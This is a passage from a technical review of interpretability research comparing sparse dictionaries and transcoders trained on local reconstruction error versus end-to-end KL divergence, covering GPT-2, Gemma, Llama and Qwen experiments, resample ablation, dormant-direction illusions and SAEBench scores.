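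The closest relative is in Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They wanted to know what changed inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B when further training turned it into a reasoning model, one that writes out long chains of thought before answering. They put the original model's MLPs back into the reasoning model and added a small transcoder at each of the 28 layers to supply the difference. Their loss combines a KL divergence on the output, a sparsity penalty and a squared error at every layer:

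$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{\lVert \hat h_\ell-h_\ell\rVert_2^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert_2^2}$$

Here h is the reasoning model's stream and ĥ is the stream of the model with the transcoders. Dividing by the squared length keeps a very large activation from counting more than an ordinary one, which avoids the problem with the first position in GPT-2.

Hu and colleagues also added what they call a bridging loss. It takes the residual stream at some layer of one model, runs it through the remaining layers of the other, and penalises any change in the predictions. Without this loss, the error at each layer stayed very low, but the predictions got considerably worse when they used transcoders at only some layers and the reasoning model's own MLPs at the rest. The predictions worsened most when they used transcoders at only the last few layers, so that these transcoders received the reasoning model's true activations.

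This is good evidence that a small squared error at every layer doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The later transcoders apparently relied on slight deviations that the earlier ones introduced. But a bridging loss wouldn't help with a single dictionary. All the other layers are already the network's own, so each term in the loss would be either zero or equal to the ordinary KL divergence.

Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, two of the researchers behind the downstream-matched loss, have since moved to a different approach. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. For comparison, they also trained transcoders for all four MLP layers of a small language model, using only the KL divergence as the reconstruction loss. The best set trained on the original network's activations raised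 cross-entropy by 0.18 when given those activations, but by around 3 when each transcoder received the activations that the earlier transcoders had produced. Transcoders trained on the activations produced by earlier transcoders failed when given the original network's activations. They had learned to compensate for each other's errors, which is the kind of solution that a penalty on intermediate activations should discourage.

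Bushnaq and colleagues don't normally train their method to match hidden activations. They argue that a perfect match would reproduce "superposition noise", the small, meaningless activity that each active feature causes along the directions of features it overlaps with. This noise doesn't have to be part of an explanation. Their method still came fairly close to the hidden activations, with a squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 when trained to match them. But it has safeguards that a KL-only dictionary lacks. It works with pieces of the network's own weights, and it has to preserve the output even when an adversary chooses which of the supposedly unimportant pieces to remove.

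## Which departures change the computation: an unused direction in layer 10

When a dictionary changes the activations in later layers, the network may still compute its answer as usual, because some of the change can lie in directions that the remaining layers don't use. Braun and colleagues found such a direction at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Their downstream-matched dictionary reproduces it badly at nearly every position, but the network's predictions hardly seem to depend on it.

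### One direction in two dictionaries

They found the direction on a map of the latents of two layer-10 dictionaries, one local and one downstream-matched. One region contains 593 latents from the local dictionary and only 2 from the downstream-matched one. The dictionaries have about 33,000 and 25,000 live latents, so the downstream-matched one would have about 450 in the region if its share were proportional to its size. The researchers could interpret some of the latents in this region, but the only shared property they found was that the latents all point away from the first principal component, the direction along which the layer's activations vary most.

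That direction is almost exactly the same as that of the very large activations at the first position. An activation's component along it is extremely large at the first position, smaller but still unusual at the document separator, and in a third range for all other tokens.

Braun and colleagues measured how well a dictionary preserves the direction by computing the correlation r between the component along it before and after reconstruction. The local dictionary preserves the direction well. For the downstream-matched dictionary, r is 0.996 at the first position but only 0.262 at the others. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the reconstruction accounts for, which is 99% at the first position and 7% elsewhere. Shrinkage alone can't explain the low figure, because shortening every reconstruction by the same factor would leave r unchanged.

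### Resample ablation

To find out whether GPT-2 needs the missing information, the researchers used resample ablation on the original network. This method replaces one part of an activation with the same part of an activation from another input. Let P be the projection onto the chosen direction, so that Pa is the part of the activation a that lies along it. For position i of a text x and position j of another text x′, the replacement is

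$$a(x)_i \leftarrow a(x)_i - P\,a(x)_i + P\,a(x')_j$$

For example, if the direction is the first axis and the other text's activation is (7, 1), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (7, 4). Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same.

Braun and colleagues scrambled this component at every position except the first and ran the remaining two blocks. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, the lowest for any of the first 30 principal components. Splicing in the whole downstream-matched dictionary raises cross-entropy by 0.144. If a network's probabilities match the real text, the increase in cross-entropy equals the KL divergence on average, so scrambling this component does roughly 7% as much damage as the dictionary.

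Resampling is milder than setting the component to zero because it inserts only values the network has produced, but the resulting combination can still be new. Grant and colleagues show this with activations that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from the centre. They prove that the only convex shape that contains every point such swaps can produce is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the layer-10 experiment, the predictions hardly changed even though some of the combined activations were probably unnatural, which strengthens the result.

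The direction is therefore a real counterpart to the unused component in the "is" and "are" example. Braun and colleagues suggest that leaving it out gives the downstream-matched dictionary a cleaner set of latents. But the 593 latents may still be useful, because each could combine something meaningful with a shared component that points away from the first principal component. Without the shared component, the same latent would appear elsewhere on the map.

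The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether the dictionary's error is harmless. A KL divergence of 0.01 is an average, and it could come from a divergence of 1 on one token in a hundred. The divergence is also measured only at the output, so it can't show whether the last two blocks worked as usual. Finally, the researchers inserted values that the network produces at these positions, but the dictionary may produce different ones. Its reconstructions there have only 32% of the original length, and a correlation doesn't show the range of the reconstructed values.

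### Directions that matter only at unusual values

The range of values matters because a direction can have no effect at any of its usual values and still change the output at an unusual one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define two kinds of direction that both look unused:

- A causally disconnected direction never affects the output, whatever value its component takes.
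- A dormant direction has almost no effect when its component takes a value from another input, but some other value would change the output substantially.

Resample ablation only inserts values from other inputs, so it can't distinguish the two, and the layer-10 direction could be either. A simple check would be to copy just this component from the dictionary's reconstruction into the original activation and measure how much the predictions change.

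Makelov and colleagues use a network with three hidden units to show how a dormant direction can mislead researchers. The network receives a number x, sets its hidden units to (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always x. The first unit is causally disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal.

We now run the network on 1 and patch in part of its activation for 5. Patching is the same operation as resample ablation, but we use it here to find where the network stores something. If the output becomes 5, the patched direction appears to hold the value of x.

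| Case | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches give the right output, and both create hidden activations that the network never produces by itself. The activation (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural (5, 0, 5) only in the first unit, which has no effect on the output. But in (3, 2, 1), the third unit still holds the old value, and the second unit, which is zero on every natural input, supplies 4 of the output's 5. The diagonal patch works because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit.

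A search that rewards only the right output gives the third unit no advantage over the diagonal. KL-only training also scores only the output, so it could use a dormant direction.

### The name experiment and the reply

Makelov and colleagues also found this effect in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name.

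They used gradient descent to find a single direction that seems to carry this information. Swapping the component along this direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders should make the network favour the wrong name. They made the swap once inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the network's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. A value above 100% means the network prefers the wrong name on average.

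| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

For the MLP, "later weights" means its output matrix, which maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later layer, so there the term means the weights of the three heads that copy the name.

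The residual-stream direction passes the test because removing the ignored part makes little difference, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed. Swapping the MLP's whole activation doesn't help, so the layer doesn't seem to pass on the order of the names normally. The trained direction apparently works like the diagonal in the three-unit network.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a fact about how networks spread information over many units, and argue that the test can reject correct explanations. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that the output weights read, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part alone changes the output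 from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

This figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one would make the loss larger, but the rescaled patch produces hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so nothing is lost. The misleading diagonal passes the test in the same way, because this network's output weights read only one direction. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't pick out the correct direction here, although their number doesn't show it.

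Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating the hidden units swaps the diagonal and the third unit. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix also reads up to 768 directions, so the test has more to distinguish.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the MLP patch made the network choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about 50% without changing the answer. But GPT-2 usually prefers the right name much more strongly. The average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% lowers the odds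 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

The MLP patch is good evidence that this layer can shift the choice of name, but poor evidence that it normally does. The difference matters for explaining the network, though it might not matter to a researcher who uses the patch to steer it.

### Deciding whether a departure is harmless

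For Grant and colleagues, too, harm depends on the claim a researcher makes. If the claim is just that a change leaves the output alone, they offer a procedure for testing it:

1. Find the natural activations closest to the altered one.
2. Use principal components to fit a flat surface through these neighbours, and find the nearest point on it to the altered activation.
3. Subtract that point from the altered activation. The difference is the departure.
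4. Add this departure to many natural activations and measure how much the output changes each time.
5. Call the departure harmless only if the largest change is below a chosen threshold.

This test is stricter than the layer-10 experiment because it uses the departure that actually occurred instead of values from other texts, and it measures the largest change, so a few bad cases show up even if the average is low. But it only tests the part of an error that leaves the usual range. If a dictionary replaced an activation with a natural one from the wrong text, the departure would be close to zero.

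The procedure can also miss effects that appear only in contexts outside the test set. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier that receives an extra number from its context. After their intervention, the classifier outputs class A, as intended, when the number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it outputs class C, which it never does at those values without the intervention. A test set with only numbers below 0.75 would not reveal this.

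They also have some evidence that keeping interventions close to natural activations helps in new situations. On an artificial task with ten classes, they trained interventions either to produce the right output or to match natural activations with the intended values. Both kinds succeeded on more than 99% of test cases, but those trained to match were closer to the natural activations, at a distance of 0.007 rather than 0.032. They also did better in a harder version, where the interventions were trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in success on the new classes.

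This resembles the choice between a KL-only and a downstream-matched dictionary. But the task was simple and the interventions weren't sparse dictionaries, so the resemblance is only a reason to test end-to-end dictionaries on unfamiliar text.

### Errors of local dictionaries

Local dictionaries also alter the activations of later layers, so the baseline for downstream error isn't zero. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that their errors seemed unusually damaging. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with a local dictionary's reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Rescaling the original activations to the reconstructions' length had almost no effect, so shrinkage didn't explain the difference.

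One possible reason was the choice of random points. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and half of them have no effect on later layers. A random error puts about half of its squared length into those unused dimensions, while a dictionary's error of the same size may lie almost entirely in the others. The random error would then change the later layers less.

Lee and Heimersheim tested this with their more realistic random baseline and with differences between pairs of real activations. Both leave out the original activation. An earlier attempt at such a correction had subtracted it, which exaggerated the effect of random changes. The dictionaries' errors no longer looked unusually damaging against these baselines, although the comparison varied considerably between layers.

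So a local dictionary's error is probably about as disruptive as any other change of the same size in the directions where activations normally vary. The error isn't random noise, however. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, and suggests that dictionaries may introduce some of the rest.

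The local dictionary is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the downstream-matched one. Even when the two cause similar errors in later layers, those layers may not be working normally.

### Tests that compare both networks

A more direct test is to remove a later component, such as an attention head, from both the original and the spliced network and compare how much their predictions worsen, as in the two-unit network. GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads and one MLP in each block, so a dictionary placed before block 6 leaves 78 components to compare. A local dictionary with the same cross-entropy increase would be a useful control, because any imperfect reconstruction will change some of the effects. Makelov and colleagues point out that some components become active only when another is removed, so an important component can still look unimportant in this test.

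Another test is to make the same intervention in the original and spliced networks and compare the responses. In the name experiment, swapping the residual-stream direction after layer 8 of the original GPT-2 small reduces the preference for the right name by 140.7%. We could splice a dictionary in at layer 6, run the spliced network on two sentences with the names in opposite orders, and swap the same direction between the runs. A similar reduction would suggest that the spliced network still carries the order of the names along that direction, while a much smaller one would suggest that it uses another route. Taking the swapped value from a spliced run also avoids inserting a full-length component into a shortened stream.

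Researchers can also check whether the altered activations lie within the range that the original network produces. Grant and colleagues suggest using the convex hull of natural activations, which contains every weighted average of them. In one of their examples, moving an altered activation into the hull switched off the hidden pathway, and the intervention no longer appeared to succeed. But the hull can also contain activations that the network never produces. In the earlier French and German example, the natural activations are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The merged reconstruction (1, 1) is their average, so it lies in the hull, although the network never has both units active at once.

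Another clue is how the network responds to small changes in an activation. Around a natural activation, GPT-2's output stays nearly constant, which researchers call a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations built from a dictionary's latents, even when these matched some of the statistics of real ones. One could therefore test whether the activations in a spliced network sit on plateaus. But an activation can fall outside the usual range without doing harm, like (1, 0, 5) in the three-unit network.

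Neither Braun and colleagues nor Lee and Heimersheim ran any of these comparisons on end-to-end dictionaries. Braun and colleagues measured errors in later layers and removed latents from the dictionaries, but they left the later components in place. They ran the layer-10 ablation only on the original network. Lee and Heimersheim also used the original network, moving its activations along the dictionaries' latents and errors. Grant and colleagues compared reconstructions with the natural range, but for ready-made dictionaries on a Llama model. Braun and colleagues have released their GPT-2 dictionaries, so others could run all of these comparisons without training new dictionaries.

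## Fine-tuning finished dictionaries on the output: Pythia and Gemma

Training a dictionary through the rest of the network from the start takes far longer than training it locally. In March 2025, Karvonen showed that a short final stage of training on the output can give a finished local dictionary the same gain in predictions at most sparsity levels. This stage's loss also includes the squared error at the dictionary's own layer, which penalizes reconstructions that drift from the network's activations. Karvonen didn't report the activations of later layers, so we don't know how much the squared-error term helps in those layers.

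### The loss and the balancing rule

The first stage is ordinary local training. For the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run, Karvonen switches to

$$L_{\text{fine-tune}} = \tfrac12\Big(\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y)\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y)+10^{-8}}$$

As before, a is the original activation and â its reconstruction, while y and ŷ are the predictions of the original and spliced networks. The number α scales the KL divergence to match the squared error, and Karvonen recomputes it for every batch. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, α is 500 and the loss is (200 + 200)/2 = 200, the same as the squared error alone. A sparsity penalty tuned for the first stage therefore has about the right strength in the second. A fixed α would need retuning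 for each model and layer, because the ratio between the two terms ranged from 50 to 1,000.

The rule works only if training treats α as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the second term would always equal the first, and the KL divergence would cancel out. With α held constant, and writing E for the squared error, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \frac{E}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla E}{E} + \frac{\nabla\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

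So the loss weighs percentage changes equally. A small step that lowers the KL divergence by 2% and raises the squared error by 1% still lowers the loss. Fine-tuning can therefore make the reconstruction worse, as long as the predictions improve by a larger percentage.

### Two different squared errors

Karvonen describes both methods as training on KL divergence plus squared error, but Karvonen computes the squared error at the dictionary's own layer, while the 2024 penalty covers only the layers after it.

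If the error at the dictionary's own layer were exactly zero, activations in every later layer would be normal. Otherwise, the two penalties can rank reconstructions differently. In the two-unit network, the reconstruction (2, −5) has a squared error of 25 at its own layer and none at the next, so only Karvonen's loss would penalise it. A small error at the splice can also grow as it passes through later blocks, and Karvonen's loss would penalise this growth only if it changed the predictions.

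Karvonen's "end-to-end" dictionaries were trained with the combined loss from the start. They therefore differ from both of the 2024 types, KL-only and downstream-matched, and the results are not a direct test of either.

### Predictions and cost

Karvonen trained top-k dictionaries with about 65,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B, keeping the 20, 40, 80 or 160 most active latents per token. Each dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. One set used the combined loss throughout, and another used it only for the last 25 million tokens. A smaller test used Pythia-160M, with 16,000 latents and k = 80.

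Fine-tuning reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20 to 50%. On Gemma, the fine-tuned dictionaries matched or beat those trained end to end from the start at k = 40, 80 and 160, and took about half as long to train. On Pythia, the fine-tuned dictionary did slightly better than the one trained end to end.

At k = 20, fine-tuning did worse than full end-to-end training and hadn't converged, so it may have needed more data or a different learning rate. The choice of latents may also matter more when a dictionary can use only 20 of them, and a short fine-tuning stage leaves less time to change it.

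At k = 160, a dictionary trained only on squared error did as well as the one trained end to end, or slightly better. This is much weaker evidence for output training than the GPT-2 small results. Some of the earlier gain may have come from correcting the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, a problem that top-k dictionaries don't have. Karvonen also used one learning rate for all the methods, so tuning it for each method might have helped the end-to-end dictionaries.

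The time saved can be much more than half. Local training needs only the activations at one layer, so researchers can stop running the network there and reuse the stored activations for several dictionaries. Output training needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which Karvonen counts as four times the computation of one forward pass. For a dictionary in the middle of the network, running the remaining layers doubles this, and training six dictionaries separately multiplies it by six. Collecting activations for output training can therefore take up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much computation as for local training.

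### KL divergence alone against the combined loss

The most important comparison for off-path activations is between fine-tuning with and without the squared error. Karvonen made this comparison on a finished top-k dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with k = 80 and about 65,000 latents. Both versions started from the same weights and trained on 25 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection.

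| Fine-tuning loss | Validation loss | Squared error at layer 12 | Errors in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence and squared error | Virtually the same | Lower | Not reported |
| KL divergence alone | Virtually the same | Significantly higher | Not reported |

Including the squared error in the loss therefore barely worsened the predictions. The KL divergence alone didn't favour the better reconstruction in this model of more than two billion parameters, just as it didn't in the small networks worked out by hand.

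Both versions had also finished local training, so they began with reconstructions fairly close to the original activations. The KL-only version still didn't stay as close as the combined one. Both versions had the same number of active latents, so a difference in sparsity can't explain the gap here, although it could partly explain the gap in GPT-2.

We still can't tell how far the later layers' activations departed from normal. Since most errors in a residual stream carry forward, I expect the KL-only version to have larger errors in later layers too. This would be easy to check, because fine-tuning already runs those layers in both networks.

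### A simple error shared by many latents

Karvonen suggests that such a short stage helps so much because local training finds useful latents but leaves one simple error that is easy to correct. The best evidence comes from very small corrections to a finished dictionary.

One experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + UV$$

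U has r columns and V has r rows, where r is the rank. Karvonen found that a rank-2 correction to the dictionary's weights achieved more than half the gain from full fine-tuning.

In the decoder, V reduces all the latent activations to two numbers and U scales two fixed directions by those numbers, so the correction to the reconstruction lies in the same plane for any text. Gemma-2-2B's stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the decoder has about 151 million weights, while the rank-2 correction has about 136,000. If each of the 65,000 latents had its own unrelated error, adjusting two shared directions could fix almost none of it. The part of the error that matters most for the predictions must therefore be largely common to many latents.

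A rank-2 change to the encoder is harder to interpret, because a small shift in many latents' activations can change which ones make the top 80. Another of Karvonen's experiments avoids this complication. It left the dictionary alone and passed its output through a small trainable layer:

$$\hat a' = \hat a + UV\hat a$$

This is equivalent to multiplying every decoder direction and the fixed offset by the matrix I + UV, where I is the identity matrix. Each latent fires on the same tokens and with the same strength as before. The change still gave roughly 60% of the gain from full fine-tuning, as did a small nonlinear layer in the same place.

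More than half of the gain therefore doesn't depend on finding different latents. This counts against Braun and colleagues' explanation that local dictionaries do worse because they learn features that matter less to the network, at least as the main explanation for these top-k dictionaries. Their criticism of squared error may still be right. Local training might slightly distort a direction that has little variance but a large effect on the output, like the "is" and "are" component. The distortion would add little to the squared error, and a low-rank correction could undo it for every latent at once. Karvonen didn't identify the directions that the correction uses, so this is only one possibility.

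The corrections made by fine-tuning and the small extra layer also overlap. Adding the layer after fine-tuning gave very little further improvement, whereas if the two fixed separate errors, their combined gain should be close to the sum of their individual gains. Karvonen found the same overlap with adapters that change the language model instead of the dictionary.

### Lower scores on SAEBench

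Cross-entropy doesn't show whether a dictionary's latents are useful for studying a network. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight tests meant to measure this more directly. Four of them matter most here:

- RAVEL changes latents to alter one fact without disturbing related ones. A good dictionary can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there.
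- The absorption test looks for latents with odd gaps. A latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss the rest, because more specific latents have taken over those words.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has confused two properties, such as profession and gender, and removes the latents for the unwanted one. The score rises if the classifier then gets the intended property right more often.
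- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most relevant to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Dictionaries trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on all four than dictionaries with similar cross-entropy that were trained on squared error alone for all or most of training. Karvonen offers three possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the gap is that output training can't shuffle activations from different texts, so each batch contains many related tokens. But the local dictionaries appear to have had the same disadvantage, because Karvonen gave all the methods identical data in the same order, without shuffling, to keep the comparison fair. The lack of shuffling could then explain the gap only if it harms output training more than local training. Larger batches mix more texts, but in a related test, fine-tuning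 with 32 texts per batch instead of 2 changed the scores only slightly. That test covered 25 million tokens of fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out an effect over a whole training run.

The second explanation is that end-to-end training finds fundamentally different latents that happen to produce similar predictions. This fits the GPT-2 results, where latents trained only on KL divergence changed from seed to seed. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same tendency in transcoders for a small language model. For single-layer transcoders, the average best-match similarity between seeds was 0.81 after local training and 0.44 after training on the output. For cross-layer transcoders, the figures were 0.61 and 0.35. However, their output training had no squared-error term, while Karvonen's end-to-end training included one. That term should have made Karvonen's latents more stable, but Karvonen didn't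 test this.

Karvonen's third suggestion is that the benchmarks may be flawed. They give higher scores to dictionaries with less entangled features, so a dictionary that faithfully describes a network's representations could score badly if those representations are entangled.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) lends some support to doubts about the tests, though for a different reason. Chanin trained four dictionaries on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four dictionaries when the test removed only ten latents. Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use either test to evaluate dictionaries.

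The lower SCR and TPP scores are therefore weak evidence against end-to-end training. The RAVEL result is stronger evidence. When Chanin scored one dictionary five times, its overall RAVEL score varied by only about 0.2%, and RAVEL was one of the few tests that could distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known true features, because RAVEL needs a real language model. Chanin also didn't audit the absorption test.

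The RAVEL result is also evidence against blaming the low scores on entanglement in the network itself. If Gemma stored a city's country and language in a way that no sparse dictionary could separate, local dictionaries should do equally badly. They did better, so a cleaner separation is possible. This doesn't show that Gemma uses the latents that separate the facts best. Testing that would require comparing the later layers.

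Fine-tuning finished dictionaries had less consistent effects. In a separate experiment, Karvonen fine-tuned dictionaries from the *SAEBench* collection, whose first stage did use shuffled activations. Those with an L1 penalty improved substantially on RAVEL and on sparse probing, which tests whether single latents match known concepts, but did worse on SCR. The top-k dictionaries changed less. They improved on SCR and TPP but did worse on RAVEL and on unlearning, the removal of unwanted knowledge. Karvonen suggests that L1 dictionaries had more to gain because they started with worse reconstructions and shrunken activations.

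### Use in later releases

Several groups have since published large collections of dictionaries for others to use. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one of them, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, say that they trained the dictionaries on squared error and then fine-tuned "a select few" with a version of Karvonen's loss:

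$$L = \frac{E + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}$$

E is again the squared error at the dictionary's own layer, and α follows Karvonen's rule. The extra weight β sets how much the KL divergence counts. With β = 1 the loss is Karvonen's, and with β = 0 it is the squared error alone. With β = 3, a 1% fall in the KL divergence would offset a 3% rise in the squared error, so a large β brings training closer to using the KL divergence alone.

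McDougall and colleagues judge how well the dictionaries preserve the network by measuring the increase in cross-entropy and the unexplained variance at the dictionary's own layer. These measures would reveal a poor reconstruction at that layer, but they don't show how the error changes in later layers.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, applied output fine-tuning to transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. They found that it can improve the network's predictions when a transcoder replaces part of the network. It changed the sparse probing scores of their ordinary transcoders by at most 1.7 points at the four layers they tested. They also reported cross-entropy and each transcoder's error in predicting its target output, but no activations from later layers.

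Two collections from 2026 for Alibaba's Qwen models rely on local training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, provides top-k dictionaries for every layer of seven models and describes no output-based stage. The team filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which often come from the first token and could otherwise dominate the squared error, as they could in GPT-2 small. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries on squared error with a penalty on the number of active latents, and evaluated them by two standard measures, the cross-entropy increase and the variance explained at the same layer. Allowing more active latents generally improved the predictions but had only a limited effect on the variance explained.

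The transcoders that Hu and colleagues used to compare a reasoning model with its predecessor are an exception. The researchers measured the error in the stream at every layer and also tested replacing only some of the layers with transcoders. The predictions were always closer to the reasoning model's than when transcoders replaced every layer, and they got steadily closer as fewer layers were replaced. If later transcoders had mainly been correcting the mistakes of earlier ones, replacing only some of the layers should have made the predictions worse.

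## Adapting the network to a fixed dictionary: Gemma and Llama

Karvonen's fine-tuning changes a finished dictionary to suit the network. Two months earlier, in January 2025, Chen and colleagues had instead kept the dictionary fixed and made small changes to the language model's weights, so that it would predict better with the dictionary in place. They trained only on the KL divergence and found that activations in later layers had also moved slightly closer to the original network's. This improvement is harder to interpret because the weights of those layers had changed too.

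### The method

Low-rank adaptation here adds a small trainable correction to each of the language model's frozen weight matrices. Karvonen's experiment used the same method on a dictionary's weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts each correction at zero, so the network at first behaves exactly as before.

A rank-64 correction to a 2,304 by 2,304 matrix has about 295,000 trainable parameters, compared with 5.3 million in the matrix itself.

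Chen and colleagues splice a frozen dictionary into the network and add such corrections, called adapters, to the attention layer and MLP of every block they adapt. They train only the adapters, minimising the KL divergence between the spliced network's predictions and the original network's. The loss has no sparsity penalty because the dictionary's weights can't change.

The type of dictionary determines which blocks can be adapted. A top-k dictionary always uses the same number of latents, so adapters can go anywhere. In a JumpReLU dictionary, each latent is active whenever its value exceeds a learned threshold. Adapters placed before the dictionary could improve the predictions simply by making more latents fire, so the researchers adapted only the blocks after it.

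### Better predictions in less time

The method was tested on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters removed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy increase that the dictionaries caused. Higher-rank adapters removed more, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

Adapting only the block right after the dictionary gave 88% of the gain. A single block can apparently correct most of the error that the adapters can correct, which fits Karvonen's evidence that much of a local dictionary's harmful error is simple and shared by many latents.

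The researchers also compared the method with the KL-only dictionaries they had trained at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On Gemma, a local top-k dictionary with adapters reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 in 12 hours, while the KL-only dictionary took 243 hours. Training the adapters required gradients through the language model for 15 million tokens, compared with 2 billion for the KL-only dictionary.

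On Llama, the adapted network's speed advantage shrank as the target loss got lower. It took 9 hours to reach a loss of 2.73, against 96 for the KL-only dictionary, but 70 hours to reach 2.70, against 156. The KL-only dictionary went on to reach 2.67, while the adapted network got no lower than 2.70. The original Llama model has a loss of 2.548, so the best KL-only dictionary raised it by about 0.12 and the best adapted version by about 0.15. This may be because training a dictionary through the network can change its latents to improve the predictions, while adapters are trained around a fixed dictionary. On Gemma, though, the adapted network ended up with the lower loss.

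Adaptation improved predictions on average but made them worse on 37% of validation tokens. Most of the improvement came from small gains spread over many tokens.

### The activation-distance test

Training on KL divergence can move activations away from their original values, as it had in GPT-2 small, so Chen and colleagues tested for this directly. They ran 500,000 validation tokens through the original network, the spliced network, and the spliced network after adaptation at rank 64. They then compared the spliced network's activations, before and after adaptation, with the original ones by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, at the dictionary's layer and at layers up to 12 further on.

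Adaptation slightly reduced the average distance and slightly raised the average cosine similarity. So in this case, training on the KL divergence alone did not move the later activations further from the original network's.

The changes were very small, however. The average distance fell by at most about 3, and the cosine similarity rose by about 0.001. For example, a rise from 0.900 to 0.901 would reduce the angle between the two activations from 25.8 to 25.7 degrees. The test also measures only *changes* in distance. The later activations still contain nearly all the error the local dictionary causes, and they could be far from the original ones.

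This is odd if we think of adaptation as repairing the activations, because adapters typically remove a third or more of the damage to the predictions but hardly change the activations. The adapters may correct a few directions that have little variance but strongly affect the output, like the "is" and "are" component. Correcting these would barely affect the distance. Or the later layers may have learned to use the altered activations differently.

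The two-unit network gives an example of the second possibility. Suppose a local dictionary reconstructs (2, 0) as (1.6, 0), so that u is 1.6 instead of 2 and the first token's probability falls from 0.881 to 0.832. If training raises the weight on u from 1 to 1.25, the probability returns to 0.881. The KL divergence is then zero, but u is still 1.6 instead of 2.

### Why the activations may have stayed close

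The experiment doesn't isolate a cause, so the explanations here are inferences. The most important factor seems to be that the dictionary is fixed. Local training had already brought its reconstructions fairly close to the original activations, and adapters in later blocks can't change those reconstructions. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, training could shorten the KL-only dictionaries' reconstructions, and doing so reduced the L1 penalty.

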